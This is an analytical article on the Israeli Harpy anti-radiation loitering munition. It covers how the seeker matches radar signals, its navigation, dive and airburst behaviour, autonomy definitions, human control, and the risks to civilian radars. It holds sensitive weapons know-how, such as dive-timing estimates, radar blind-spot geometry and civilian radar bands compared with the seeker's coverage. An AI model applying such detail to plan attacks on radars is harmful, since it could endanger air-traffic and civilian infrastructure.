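Matching a signal against stored ranges doesn't require machine learning. People set the ranges, and the software checks whether the measurements fall within them. To build a trained classifier, engineers collect many example signals, label each with the radar that sent it, and let an algorithm adjust the program until its output agrees with the labels. The algorithm derives the boundary between one radar and another from the examples, so nobody specifies a permitted range for the pulse interval.

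*Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* reports an experiment of this kind. Its training data contain pulse intervals from ten emitters. Six have different patterns, and the other four are all staggered but with different values. To imitate real conditions, on average a fifth of the pulses are missing and there are two spurious pulses for every five real ones. The test data come from changed conditions, because a classifier that does well on familiar signals may do much worse in a different environment.

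A library's mistakes are easier to predict than a trained classifier's. In the worked example, anyone who has the library can calculate before launch that Entry 2 will accept 2,910 MHz at a tolerance of 5% and reject it at 1%. With a trained classifier, an engineer generally has to test the signal to see how the classifier identifies it. SIPRI calls such systems "black boxes" for this reason, and lists their unpredictability among the reasons machine learning in weapons had not moved beyond experiments by 2017.

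A trained classifier also has difficulty with unfamiliar signals. A basic classifier with ten categories will assign an eleventh type of radar to one of the ten unless its designers add a way to reject signals that fit none of them. A library already rejects such signals, because a signal outside every range matches no entry.

Still, stored rules aren't automatically safer. If a stored range is too wide, Harpy will make the same false match every time it meets the same signal. A well-trained classifier might avoid the mistake by using subtle differences that no library entry includes. Both methods depend on good recordings, and a classifier usually needs far more of them. According to both SIPRI and the paper on the 2023 experiment, secrecy is an obstacle because armed forces rarely share such data.

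No first-hand source says that Harpy uses machine learning. IAI calls the weapon "fully autonomous" on its product page, but this only means that it needs no operator, and a program with fixed rules can also run without one. IAI doesn't mention machine learning or artificial intelligence on that page, in its 2016 announcement of the NG or in its 2025 brochure. Palladyne AI, the American licensee, doesn't claim that Harpy uses them either. Its product page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, says the seeker can "locate and identify frequencies", which is vague but doesn't suggest a trained classifier.

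Indirect evidence suggests that Harpy uses stored rules. The Aviationist's "preprogrammed database" and Defense Update's "library" both sound like stored descriptions. The timing also fits, since IAI unveiled the NG only a year before SIPRI reported that machine learning for target recognition was still experimental. In 2026 the American advocacy group ARI listed "Harpy-class loitering munitions" among the autonomous weapons that armed forces have used for decades, and contrasted these older systems with ones that engineers train on data. However, it names only the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems as running on simple if-then code, and offers no evidence about Harpy's software.

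IAI's silence about machine learning is by itself only weak evidence that Harpy doesn't use it, because the company says nothing about most of the seeker. It is still some evidence, because machine learning is now a selling point in this market. *Cognitive EW*, a product page from the American shipbuilder and defence company HII, advertises an "ML-powered" system that detects, fingerprints and classifies radar signals. If Harpy had a comparable feature, IAI would probably have mentioned it in its October 2025 brochure.

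IAI could have added a classifier in an unannounced update. Someone could also use machine learning on the ground, for example to sort recordings before writing the library. In that case, Harpy would still compare signals with stored ranges, and outsiders would see no difference.

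## How does Harpy search, dive and break off?

Harpy's wings fold so that it fits into its narrow canister. According to The Aviationist, a rocket motor pushes the weapon out, and the wings unfold immediately afterwards. Without the rocket, a small propeller engine would need a few hundred metres of runway to reach flying speed. At a steady acceleration of five times gravity (a made-up figure for illustration), Harpy would reach 165 km/h in just under a second and within about 21 m. A battery can therefore launch it from a road or a field, and Defense Update says it can also be launched from the deck of a landing ship.

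The rocket burns out quickly and a piston engine takes over, driving a two-blade propeller at the rear, which leaves the nose free for the seeker. *Development and prospect of anti-radiation unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice of engine by comparing such drones with anti-radiation missiles. A missile flies for seconds or minutes, so a solid-fuel rocket is enough, but a drone that must wait for hours needs an engine that burns little fuel. The engine can be cheap because it makes only one flight.

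The review by Zhu, who works for the Chinese drone maker Xi'an ASN, lists a 38-horsepower rotary engine for Harpy, a cruising speed of 200 km/h, a patrol speed of 165 km/h, a top speed in level flight of 250 km/h and an endurance of about five hours. Flight International reported that China bought Harpys in 1994, so Chinese engineers may know the weapon well, but IAI has not confirmed these figures. They appear to describe the original version, not the Harpy NG.

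### Does Harpy need satellite navigation?

People set the waypoints before launch, but Harpy must work out its own position to follow them. Zhu and colleagues list its navigation as GPS combined with dead reckoning, which means calculating position from a known starting point, speed, heading and elapsed time. Dead reckoning needs no outside signal, but its errors grow, mostly because of wind. If the crosswind is 5 m/s stronger than the value the computer uses, Harpy will be 18 km off course after an hour, almost the full 20 km width of the patrol area in the invented plan above.

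Palladyne AI advertises that Harpy can operate on "GNSS-denied" battlefields, where an enemy jams GPS and similar satellite systems. IAI doesn't repeat this claim on its current product page or in its 2025 brochure. The claim could mean, among other things, that Harpy still uses satellites through an antenna that filters out jamming, or that it falls back on dead reckoning, with an error that grows as it flies. IAI makes such an antenna, the ADA. *Israel at Aero India 2017* (2017), an exhibition catalogue from SIBAT, the Israeli defence ministry's export office, says that a range of operational systems use the ADA but doesn't name Harpy.

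It is harder to believe that Harpy navigates just as well without satellites. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues still listed cheap, reliable navigation without satellites among the key technical problems that developers of these drones had to solve. IAI may have solved it, but neither IAI nor Palladyne AI has published accuracy figures.

Jamming should matter much less in the dive, because the seeker measures the radar's direction from the aircraft and Harpy can home in on the signal without knowing its own position or the radar's. Harpy does need to know its position to follow its route and to locate its patrol area, any boundary on attacks and the area where it destroys itself, so a navigation error could also bring it within reach of radars it was not meant to attack.

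### From patrol to dive

Harpy patrols slowly to save fuel, and its seeker searches throughout the patrol. At 165 km/h, one lap around the edge of the hypothetical 30 km by 20 km rectangle takes 36 minutes.

After the match, Harpy must fly to a point above the radar before it dives. Published accounts barely describe this approach, which may take much longer than the dive. If Harpy and the radar are at opposite corners of the rectangle, they are 36 km apart, and the approach takes 13 minutes at patrol speed or nearly nine at 250 km/h.

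No source explains how Harpy determines when to dive. One simple method would be to fly towards the signal as its angle below the horizon grows, and to dive when the radar is almost directly underneath.

According to The Aviationist, IAI emphasises vertical attack because most air-defence systems have a blind spot above them where they can't detect or engage a target. The blind spot exists because search radars are designed to find distant aircraft, which appear low in the sky, so most of the energy is directed there. If, for example, the beam reaches up to 60 degrees above the horizon, the gap overhead at 15,000 ft (4,572 m) is a circle with a radius of about 2.6 km. The gap is a cone that narrows towards the antenna, and an aircraft that dives straight down the middle stays inside it all the way.

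This protection is limited. Harpy has to cross airspace that the radar covers before it reaches the gap, and there is often a second radar some kilometres away that can cover the gap from the side.

A vertical dive also has a drawback, because the radar's beam doesn't point upwards and the seeker can detect only the antenna's leakage. The short distance helps, since the signal at 4.5 km is more than 100 times as strong as at 50 km. Even so, Zhu and colleagues write that a weapon of this kind must be able to find and attack a radar using the leakage from its sides and back, and that designers will need to keep making seekers more sensitive.

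Harpy has to correct its aim quickly near the ground. Zhu and colleagues describe its airframe as a delta wing with side-force panels, upright surfaces that let an aircraft move sideways without banking first. The panels would help Harpy make small corrections in the dive, although an airframe suited to hours of efficient flight can't be as agile as a missile.

Sources disagree on how steeply Harpy dives. Defense Update describes only a near-vertical dive, while Palladyne AI describes "shallow or steep dive profiles" from any direction. The angle may vary by version, since the Harpy NG shares its airframe with the Harop, which SIBAT says can attack at any angle from horizontal to vertical.

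### Why the warhead bursts above the antenna

Defense Update reports that Harpy detonates its warhead just above the target to do the most damage to the antenna and the surrounding equipment. A radar antenna is large, light and full of delicate parts, so fragments can disable it without a direct hit. A burst overhead throws fragments down across the antenna, the cables, nearby vehicles and anyone standing close by. If the warhead exploded after hitting the ground, the soil would absorb many of the fragments.

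A burst in the air also makes up for a miss, but only a small one, because the fragments spread out as they fly. The number that hit each square metre falls roughly with the square of the distance, so at 40 m it is about 1/64 of what it is at 5 m.

To burst above the target, the munition must sense that it is close. Zhu and colleagues say that anti-radiation drones use either a proximity fuze, which does this, or a contact fuze, which sets off the warhead on impact. Defense Update's description suggests that Harpy has a proximity fuze, perhaps with a contact fuze as a backup. The height of the burst is not public. The Aviationist writes that the warhead allows "total destruction" of the radar, which seems optimistic for a charge that may weigh only 15 kg. Destroying the antenna is enough to put a battery out of action, even if its computers and crew survive.

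### How long the dive takes

From Harpy's reported maximum altitude of 15,000 ft, at its reported top speed of 225 knots (116 m/s), a vertical descent takes

$$t=\frac{4{,}572\ \text{m}}{116\ \text{m/s}}\approx 40\ \text{s}$$

A dive from 5,000 ft would take about 13 seconds. IAI has not published Harpy's dive speed or starting height, so both results are only illustrations.

Zhu and colleagues give a dive speed of 400–500 km/h. The Aviationist gives a top speed of 225 knots (417 km/h) and attributes it to the engine, but this figure falls within the dive range and may be a dive speed.

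A rough calculation supports the range. If the propeller turns 70% of the engine's 38 horsepower into useful work, its thrust at 250 km/h is about 280 newtons, and in level flight this equals the drag. In a vertical dive the weight of the aircraft, about 1,320 newtons at 135 kg, does the pulling instead. Drag grows with the square of the speed, so the two balance at

$$v=250\ \text{km/h}\times\sqrt{\frac{1{,}320}{280}}\approx 540\ \text{km/h}$$

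The real limit would be somewhat lower, since Harpy has burned fuel by then and an idling propeller adds drag. Harpy also has to gain speed first, but if it starts at 165 km/h and approaches a limit of 450 km/h, the descent from 15,000 ft takes about 41 seconds, close to the simple estimate.

The forty-second dive is 1/180 the length of a two-hour patrol and about 1/800 that of a nine-hour flight. The radar's crew may have hours to notice something circling overhead, but once it dives they have less than a minute to recognise it and switch off the radar.

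### What happens if the radar switches off?

The sources disagree about what Harpy does when the signal disappears during an attack. Defense Update writes that it "can abort the attack and continue loitering", while The Aviationist says that the attack ends automatically. A Taiwanese thesis on the Israeli navy also describes Harpy suspending the attack, in the appendix *哈比無人攻擊載具照片暨性能諸元*, but its text comes from a weapons website and follows Defense Update so closely that it is barely an independent source. But Flight International reported in 2000 that Harpy "is able to attack targets that have switched off the emitter".

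The conflict could come from differences between versions of Harpy. A Harpy with a camera could keep flying towards a silent radar because it would still see the antenna. But in the same report, Flight International said that South Korea might get sensors for attacking non-radiating targets in a future version. In January 2005, Flight International still described a sensor combining radar detection and a camera as a planned improvement. IAI now calls the Mini Harpy the only loitering munition with both kinds of seeker, which implies that the full-size Harpy still doesn't have both. IAI could also have changed what Harpy does after a radar shuts down by updating its software, without telling the public.

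Harpy could attack a silent radar without a camera if it stored the last direction or estimated location of the signal and kept diving towards it. Zhu and colleagues say that anti-radiation missiles do this, and that they become less accurate the farther they are from the radar when it goes silent. If the seeker's last measurement was off by one degree, a Harpy 2,300 m above the radar would miss by about 40 m, while one at 230 m would miss by about 4 m.

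Zhu and colleagues write that an anti-radiation drone's response to a radar switching off generally depends on the drone's height. If it is still high enough to pull out safely, it climbs back to a patrol altitude and searches again, but below that height it continues its attack using stored guidance data. They also write that Tacit Rainbow, an American anti-radiation drone from the 1980s, could either finish its attack from stored data or return to patrol, so both options were at least under development when IAI was designing Harpy.

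The mixture makes physical sense. To pull out of a vertical dive, an aircraft must fly a quarter circle, losing height equal to the circle's radius. At 116 m/s and an acceleration of four times gravity (another invented value), the radius is about 340 m, which Harpy covers in about three seconds. Harpy therefore can't climb away in roughly the last three seconds of its dive, and by then the remembered direction is good enough for a damaging burst.

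The Aviationist's statement therefore can't be true for the entire dive unless "aborted" includes swerving to one side or crashing without detonating. The table below shows what each possibility would mean, assuming a speed of 116 m/s and an error of one degree.

| Possible behaviour | Radar goes silent 20 s before impact | Radar goes silent 2 s before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Always breaks off | Climbs and resumes its patrol | Too low to climb away, so it crashes or swerves |
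| Breaks off only above a set height | Climbs and resumes its patrol | Continues and misses by about 4 m |
| Always continues from memory | Continues and misses by about 40 m | Continues and misses by about 4 m |
| Continues with a camera | Can still correct its aim | Has little time left to correct its aim |

The last explanation is **loose reporting**. Flight International makes its claim in one sentence of a short news item and names no source. It may have credited the existing weapon with an ability that IAI was offering only for later models. StrategyPage seems to have made a similar mistake about onboard cameras. The Aviationist's claim is just as brief, and it could easily have left out an exception for the last few seconds to keep things simple.

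IAI lists "abort and re-attack" for the Mini Harpy but doesn't mention it in its Harpy brochure. Likewise, SIBAT lists an abort capability for the Harop but not for the Harpy NG. These omissions are weak evidence against an automatic abort, because for the Mini Harpy and Harop the term probably refers to an operator's order.

Harpy probably breaks off its dive if it is high enough and otherwise continues. Defense Update would then be right about most of the dive, and Flight International about the end of it. This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues described a class of weapons and did not attribute this behaviour to Harpy specifically.

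If Harpy does break off, it has to climb again. At 5 m/s, a rate assumed here for illustration, it needs ten minutes to regain 3,000 m. A crew that switches off its radar early in the dive may therefore gain several minutes, but Harpy is still overhead and now has a good estimate of the radar's position.

### If Harpy finds no radar

A Harpy that finds nothing to attack flies to an area that the planners chose before launch and destroys itself there. Zhu and colleagues write that anti-radiation drones in general do this when they reach their maximum patrol time. According to the Taiwanese appendix, Harpy does it before its fuel runs out, so that the enemy can't use the drone. An intact Harpy would be valuable to the enemy because it carries the emitter library.

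These accounts all leave out how Harpy destroys itself. It may set off its warhead in the air, which would scatter debris over a wide area, or dive into the ground. Either way, planners have to choose a place where falling wreckage will do no harm, and Harpy has to reach it at the end of its flight, when uncorrected navigation errors have had the most time to grow.

Harpy has no landing gear or parachute, although recovering unused munitions would save money. According to The Aviationist, this equipment would have made the munition heavier, more expensive and more complicated, and reduced its performance in flight. Every Harpy would have to carry it, including those that find a target and never need it. A crew would also have to approach an aircraft that had just landed with a live warhead. IAI did attach simple external landing gear to its prototypes so that engineers could recover and study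 them after test flights.

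## What does Harpy decide alone, and can a person stop it?

Once Harpy is in the air, its seeker and software determine which radar it attacks and when. "Decide" is a loose word for this, because the munition only applies a program to the signals it receives. But the outcome depends on those signals, and no published account of the basic version describes a person approving the attack. The table below breaks down the decisions that lead to an attack.

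| Decision | Who or what makes it | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Which types of radar it may attack | People, before launch | Whether the crew or a distant author of the library has the last word |
| In which area | The crew, before launch | Whether the edge of the patrol area also limits attacks |
| During what period | The crew, through the launch time and the length of the patrol | Whether the crew can also set a start and end time for attacks |
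| Which particular radar | Harpy | Whether a crew with a data link can assign one |
| In what order, if several transmit | People write the rule and Harpy applies it | The rule, including how it separates two radars of the same type |
| When to attack | Harpy, after a match | How long it checks a signal before it commits itself |
| Whether to break off | Harpy, if the signal stops early in the dive (inferred) | Whether a person can order it to |

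The enemy also has some influence over which radar Harpy attacks. If three listed radars are in the area and only one crew switches its radar on, Harpy can attack only that one.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes the division similarly. In a passage from *Army of None* that Bode and Watts quote, he writes that the person launching Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and period, "but the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it targets". He had earlier called the weapon a "notable exception" to the rule that autonomous weapons did not generally exist yet, in CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014). He added that the technology behind it was not particularly sophisticated. Even a very simple program can choose among radars when the crew has not specified one.

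### How the HARM differs

Like Harpy, the American HARM missile homes on radar signals, but a pilot normally fires it at a radar that somebody has already detected. HARM also has much less time to search. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives it about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles (90 km), whereas Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles (480 km).

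By these figures, Harpy's search can last about 33 times as long as the HARM's whole flight. A radar on a truck driving at 40 km/h can move 3 km during the HARM's 4.5-minute flight and 100 km during a Harpy search of up to 2.5 hours, so the radar that Harpy attacks may have been in another district when the crew launched it.

The contrast is less sharp than it appears from these numbers, because a missile of this kind may also have to find its target after launch. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, described the process to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026). The pilot believes there is an enemy radar and fires. The missile flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls it after launch. Horowitz didn't name the HARM, but his description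 fits it. He classes such a missile as semi-autonomous, even though it could hit a different radar from the one the pilot had in mind.

If a HARM hits a radar other than the one the pilot chose, it has hit the wrong target. Harpy's crew doesn't choose a specific radar, so a strike on any radar of a listed type in the right area can't be a mistake of this kind.

SIPRI makes a similar distinction. It says that most guided munitions use autonomy only to attack a target that people have assigned, and doubts whether such weapons should count as autonomous. Its main exception is the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles. SIPRI says this works very much like a loitering weapon. The distinction depends on whether people assign the weapon a target or an area, so a fast missile can belong in the same category as a slow drone.

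### Have people already selected the target?

One could argue that people make the whole targeting decision before launch. They fix the type of radar, the place and the hours, and the software has no discretion within those limits. If a commander orders pilots to destroy every missile-guidance radar in a valley before dawn, most people would say the commander chose the targets, even if the commander didn't know how many there were. On this view, Harpy carries out the same kind of order with fewer people.

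But each pilot in this comparison can also look at a particular radar and decide not to attack it, because of what is next to it or because the attack no longer seems worthwhile. Harpy removes that choice, and the commander's general order doesn't replace it.

Suppose the invented patrol area from the planning example contains two Type A radars, one alone in a field and the other beside a block of flats. Harpy attacks whichever radar is switched on first by its crew, so the warhead could explode beside the flats. The program and everything the planner knew at launch are the same in either case, so the planner's decision can't explain why one radar was hit and the other was spared.

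A defender of the first view could reply that the planner accepted both outcomes in advance. That is a fair answer if the planner knew about the flats and judged the attack justified anyway, but a poor one if the battery parked there after the last reconnaissance photograph. The larger the area and the longer the patrol, the more such changes the planner has to foresee. Bode and Watts quote the British organisation Article 36, which argues more generally that, in any given environment, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make a weapon less predictable and so reduce human control.

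The disagreement hardly matters for some missions. Over open sea, if every radar that could match belongs to an enemy warship, a planner may have good reasons to attack any of them, and knowing which one Harpy will hit would add little. Over a populated coast, knowing this could change the planner's decision.

Human choice also has limits. A pilot who picks a radar for a HARM may know it only as a symbol on a screen, produced by a receiver that compares the signal with a library much as Harpy does. The pilot may not know about the flats either, but can combine the symbol with a map, a briefing and recent radio reports, and can then hold fire.

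Germany, the UK and the United States all began developing loitering weapons that could attack without an operator's approval, but later cancelled the programmes. SIPRI lists controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason, alongside cost and technical problems. SIPRI also says the U.S. Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

The first view is still right about responsibility. Horowitz told Schneider that American policy and law require a person to be accountable for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. The people who launch Harpy are responsible for the attack, but that doesn't mean they chose the radar it destroys. It seems more accurate to say that they chose a description of a target and Harpy found something that matched it.

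### What the definitions count as selecting

The U.S. Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both define autonomous weapons by who or what selects the target. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the American definition, in a directive from January 2023, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new directive defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no difference to Harpy.

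This wording may change. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported that a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

The 2023 text contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples of such groups include a "particular formation of enemy tanks" and a "particular flotilla of enemy vessels", which already exist and which somebody presumably knows about. These examples make it hard to accept that Harpy's crew has selected a group, namely every Type A radar in the patrol area that night, because the crew may not know whether there are any.

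Just Security therefore says that Harpy was "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. That caution is reasonable because the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly an operator must define a group of targets. If reconnaissance had found one battery with three radars, and the crew drew a small patrol area around it, those radars might count as a group. But the battery could drive away during Harpy's flight. Just Security raises the same problem with a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

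The directive has a separate rule for "fire and forget" munitions like the HARM. It treats them as semi-autonomous if their users' tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected target. A short flight towards a known radar helps to meet that condition, but a two-hour search for an unknown radar doesn't, because no target has been selected.

The definition in the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons fits Harpy more directly. Under it, a person activates the weapon, but the strike begins when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the strike will happen. An emitter library is a target profile, so writing or loading one doesn't count as selecting a target under the ICRC's definition.

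The next table applies both definitions to four cases. The entries are inferences from the definitions' wording, although Horowitz also classes the last case as semi-autonomous.

| Case | U.S. directive, 2023 | ICRC, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy attacks any matching radar | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Harpy attacks unless an operator stops it | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Autonomous, since a sensor match still triggers the strike |
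| Harpy attacks only a radar that an operator assigns in flight | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| A pilot fires a missile at a radar already detected | Semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous, since the pilot chose the radar |

Adding a button that cancels an attack doesn't change Harpy's classification as autonomous. The directive, as quoted by DefenseScoop, includes weapons with an operator override in that class if they can select and engage targets without further input.

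Neither definition bans the weapons it covers. The Department of Defense requires both classes of weapon to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. According to Just Security, this doesn't mean constant control, and in 2016 the U.S. mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague. The classification could still matter in practice if American forces bought the Harpys that Palladyne AI is licensed to build. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers the acquisition of guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review and approval.

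### Did Harpy ever have a data link?

An operator can assign or cancel a target in flight only if Harpy has a data link, and the evidence on whether it has one is contradictory. In December 2000, Flight International reported that IAI was developing a version with a link. A crew would launch a "squadron" of Harpys, which would loiter, receive continuous updates about potential targets, and then attack in an order of priority set by a ground station or an aircraft.

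In November 2002, Flight International reported that China had signed a $100 million deal for "a large number" of Harpys of the latest version, which "is equipped with a datalink". An operator on the ground or in the air could use the link to assign the weapon to a specific emitter. But in January 2005, the magazine described a current version that flies to its area, waits for a signal and dives, and said an improved version "will have a datalink".

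The reports may differ because IAI had finished the link by 2002 but not fitted it to Harpys already in service. The "current version" of 2005 would then be the older stock. The two reports also describe the Chinese deal differently. The 2002 report calls it a new purchase, while the 2005 report says that China bought Harpys in 1994 and contracted for an upgrade in 2003. If these were the same deal, the Harpy with a link may have been a version China had ordered but not yet received.

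The 2005 report is also weaker evidence than its date suggests, because its account of the improved version closely follows the one from December 2000. Both describe the "squadron", the continuous updates and the priorities sent from the ground or an aircraft. The reporter may have reused an old description without checking how far the work had progressed.

In all three reports, the Harpy with the link also has a sensor that combines a radar receiver and a camera. The full-size Harpy apparently still lacks such a sensor, so this version probably never became a standard product, at least not in full. IAI could have kept the link and dropped the camera, but no source reports this.

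Later accounts don't settle the matter. SIPRI wrote in 2017 that the original Harpy "operates in complete autonomy", while the Harpy NG and the Harop also have a mode in which an operator takes part. It describes operators in that mode using optical and infrared sensors, which fits the Harop, but no reliable source says that the Harpy NG has a camera. SIPRI may have applied a description of the Harop to both weapons.

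Bode and Watts say that Harpy acquired a data link for remote target designation "sometime during the early 2000s", but the December 2000 Flight International report they cite shows only that IAI was working on one. They also cite IAI's product page for a "communication range of 200km", so the oddly short 200 km range in their catalogue could be the radio's range, not the aircraft's. The figure is the best evidence that some version of Harpy can communicate after launch, but it doesn't show what the messages contain. The link might only report Harpy's position and condition, or it might also accept orders.

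IAI currently markets Harpy as "fully autonomous". This doesn't rule out a data link, since a weapon that needs no instructions may still be able to receive them. Horowitz told Schneider that effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links, but he wasn't speaking specifically about Harpy.

### What could a person do with a link?

Suppose that Harpy does have a link that accepts orders. The curve of the earth then limits where it works. For a ground antenna near sea level and flat terrain, the lowest altitude at which an aircraft is still in radio contact is roughly

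$$h\approx\left(\frac{d}{4.12}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the altitude in metres and $d$ the distance in kilometres. At 200 km, Harpy has to stay above about 2,360 m. At 400 km, it would have to fly at more than 9,400 m, about twice its reported maximum altitude. A crew whose Harpy was loitering that far away would need an aircraft or another relay in between, which may be why Flight International mentions control from the air.

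Harpy also loses contact as it dives. The middle of the invented patrol area is 164 km from the launcher, so the link works there down to an altitude of about 1,580 m. In a vertical dive from 3,000 m at 116 m/s, Harpy passes that altitude after 12 seconds. It then falls for almost 14 more seconds, unable to receive orders from the ground station.

An operator could have much longer than 12 seconds to respond if Harpy reported the match as soon as it left its patrol, because its approach to the radar can take several minutes. If it reported only the start of the dive, the operator would have to read the message, judge the target and send an order before contact was lost. No source says whether or when Harpy would send such a report.

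Even with enough time, the operator may have too little information. Harpy has no camera, but it could send the frequency, pulse interval, direction and matching library entry. This is the same information that led to the attack, so an operator who saw nothing else would usually have no reason to disagree with the match. To discover the block of flats, the operator would need another source, such as a drone with a camera or a recent report from troops nearby.

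The Harop shows what a fuller kind of control involves. Bode and Watts identify four points at which its operator can exercise control:

- choosing the area where it loiters
- redirecting it in flight
- inspecting the target on video before the attack
- calling off the attack if the situation changes

The operator of a basic Harpy chooses only the area. A data link could let the operator redirect the weapon or cancel its attack, but would not let them see the target.

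Operators can also make mistakes when they have good information. SIPRI cites the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system reportedly detected the aircraft correctly and showed the crew that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a combat aircraft descending towards them. A Harpy operator with several munitions approaching several radars at once could make a similar mistake, with much less information.

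Whether a person can stop Harpy also depends on what it does when no order arrives. If it attacks unless someone objects, jamming the link removes the operator's veto and the attack goes ahead. Jamming protects the radar if Harpy has to wait for approval. Requiring approval gives the operator real control over each attack, but it takes away much of the advantage of sending an autonomous weapon against a well-equipped air defence. Brookings argues that human approval makes autonomous weapons in general less useful where the enemy blocks communications, which is where they would otherwise be most valuable. No public information shows which arrangement a Harpy with a link would use.

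Outsiders can't fill this gap by watching the weapon in action. Bode and Watts write that it isn't possible to verify whether and when crews operate Harpy and Harop in autonomous or manual modes, and the doubt they attribute to the ICRC also concerns use in the field. A radar destroyed on an operator's order looks the same as one that Harpy attacked without one. Only the army's records, such as its orders and any messages sent over the link, could show the difference.

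## How could Harpy attack a civilian or unintended radar?

Nobody reviews a match before the basic Harpy dives, so a mistake that a person might have noticed leads to an attack. Harpy can attack the wrong radar because it misidentifies the type, or because it identifies the type correctly but the radar belongs to someone its users did not mean to attack. Narrower library entries reduce the first kind of error but do little to prevent the second. Some attacks also go wrong even though Harpy hits the radar its users wanted to destroy.

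The examples in the table are hypothetical and based on published descriptions of the weapon.

| Cause | Example | Does Harpy identify the type correctly? | Would narrower library entries help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong library entry | An analyst stores an airport radar's signal under the name of an enemy radar | No | No |
| Outdated library entry | The enemy has handed its old coastal radars to a port authority | Yes | No |
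| Similar signal | A weather radar falls inside the ranges for a search radar | No | Yes |
| Several owners | A civilian airport uses the same model as an air base | Yes | No |
| Ship entering the area | A neutral frigate carries a listed radar | Yes | No |
| Decoy | A transmitter on a trailer imitates a missile-guidance radar | No | Only against a crude imitation |
| Navigation error | Harpy strays across a border and finds a listed type there | Yes | No |
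| People near the target | A listed radar stands beside a clinic | Yes | No |

### Errors in the library

Before storing a radar signal, someone has to record it and work out which radar sent it. This is difficult when radars are close together. If an aircraft records a signal from 100 km away and the measured bearing to the source is off by one degree, the apparent source is about 1.7 km from the real one. An analyst with only that bearing may be unable to tell whether the signal came from an airport's radar or from a missile battery beside the runway.

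If the analyst guesses wrong, the library holds the airport radar's values under the battery's name. A seeker that works perfectly can then closely match the airport radar to that entry, and a narrower tolerance won't prevent it. Every munition that carries the same file will repeat the error, whereas a chance measurement error may affect only one munition on one pass.

An entry that was right when written can also be wrong ten years later. Radars stay in service for decades. In 2015, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the US federal government's radio frequencies, expected the country's long-range air traffic radars to run for at least another twenty years (*1300-1350 MHz*, 2015). In that time, an army may sell a radar or pass it to a civilian authority without changing its signal. Harpy would still recognise the radar's type but could not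 tell from the signal that its owner had changed.

### Which civilian radars can the seeker receive?

Spectrum authorities publish the bands that civilian radars use, so readers can compare them with the frequency coverage that FlightGlobal, the website of Flight International, reported for the original Harpy and the Harpy NG.

En-route radars, which follow airliners between airports, can operate from 1,215 to 1,400 MHz, according to NTIA's *1240-1300 MHz* (2015). NTIA (2021) puts airport surveillance radars at 2,700–2,900 MHz. This seems to be the main band for civilian airport radars worldwide, according to ITU (2015), a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use. NTIA's *2900-3100 MHz* (2014) covers ships' navigation radars and the upper part of the American weather radar band. Many ships also carry a radar at around 9.4 GHz,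 though that row of the table is based on general radar engineering.

| Civilian radar | Band | Original Harpy, 2–18 GHz | Harpy NG, 0.8–18 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| En-route air traffic control | 1,215–1,400 MHz | Outside | Inside |
| Airport surveillance | 2,700–2,900 MHz | Inside | Inside |
| American weather network | 2,700–3,000 MHz | Inside | Inside |
| Ship navigation, lower band | 2,900–3,100 MHz | Inside | Inside |
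| Other ground radars for air navigation | 9,000–9,200 MHz | Inside | Inside |
| Ship navigation, upper band | about 9,300–9,500 MHz | Inside | Inside |

If the claimed coverage is right, even the original Harpy could receive most of these radars, and the NG added the en-route ones.

But "inside" means only that the seeker can receive the signal, and Harpy attacks only if the signal also matches a library entry. One airport radar in the ITU's list can transmit at up to 2,900 MHz and send between 973 and 1,040 pulses per second, each 0.6 microseconds long. At 2,880 MHz and 1,000 pulses per second, it would satisfy two of the three ranges for the invented Entry 2 in the earlier example, using the wide tolerance of 5%. Harpy would still ignore it because its pulses are only about one-sixteenth as long as the third range requires.

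A real library might not separate civilian and military radars so easily. The ITU also lists typical values for military radars in this part of the spectrum. The next table compares six rotating-antenna airport radars with a class that the ITU describes as naval surveillance and ground air defence.

| Measurement | Six airport radars | Naval and ground air-defence class |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier frequency | 2,700–2,900 MHz | 2,700–3,100 MHz |
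| Pulse width | 0.4–89 µs | 0.1–200 µs |
| Pulses per second | 722–1,172 | 300–10,000 |
| Horizontal beam width | 1.3–1.6° | 1.1–2° |
| Rotation | 60–90° per second | 30–180° per second |
| Peak power | 22–1,400 kW | 60–200 kW |

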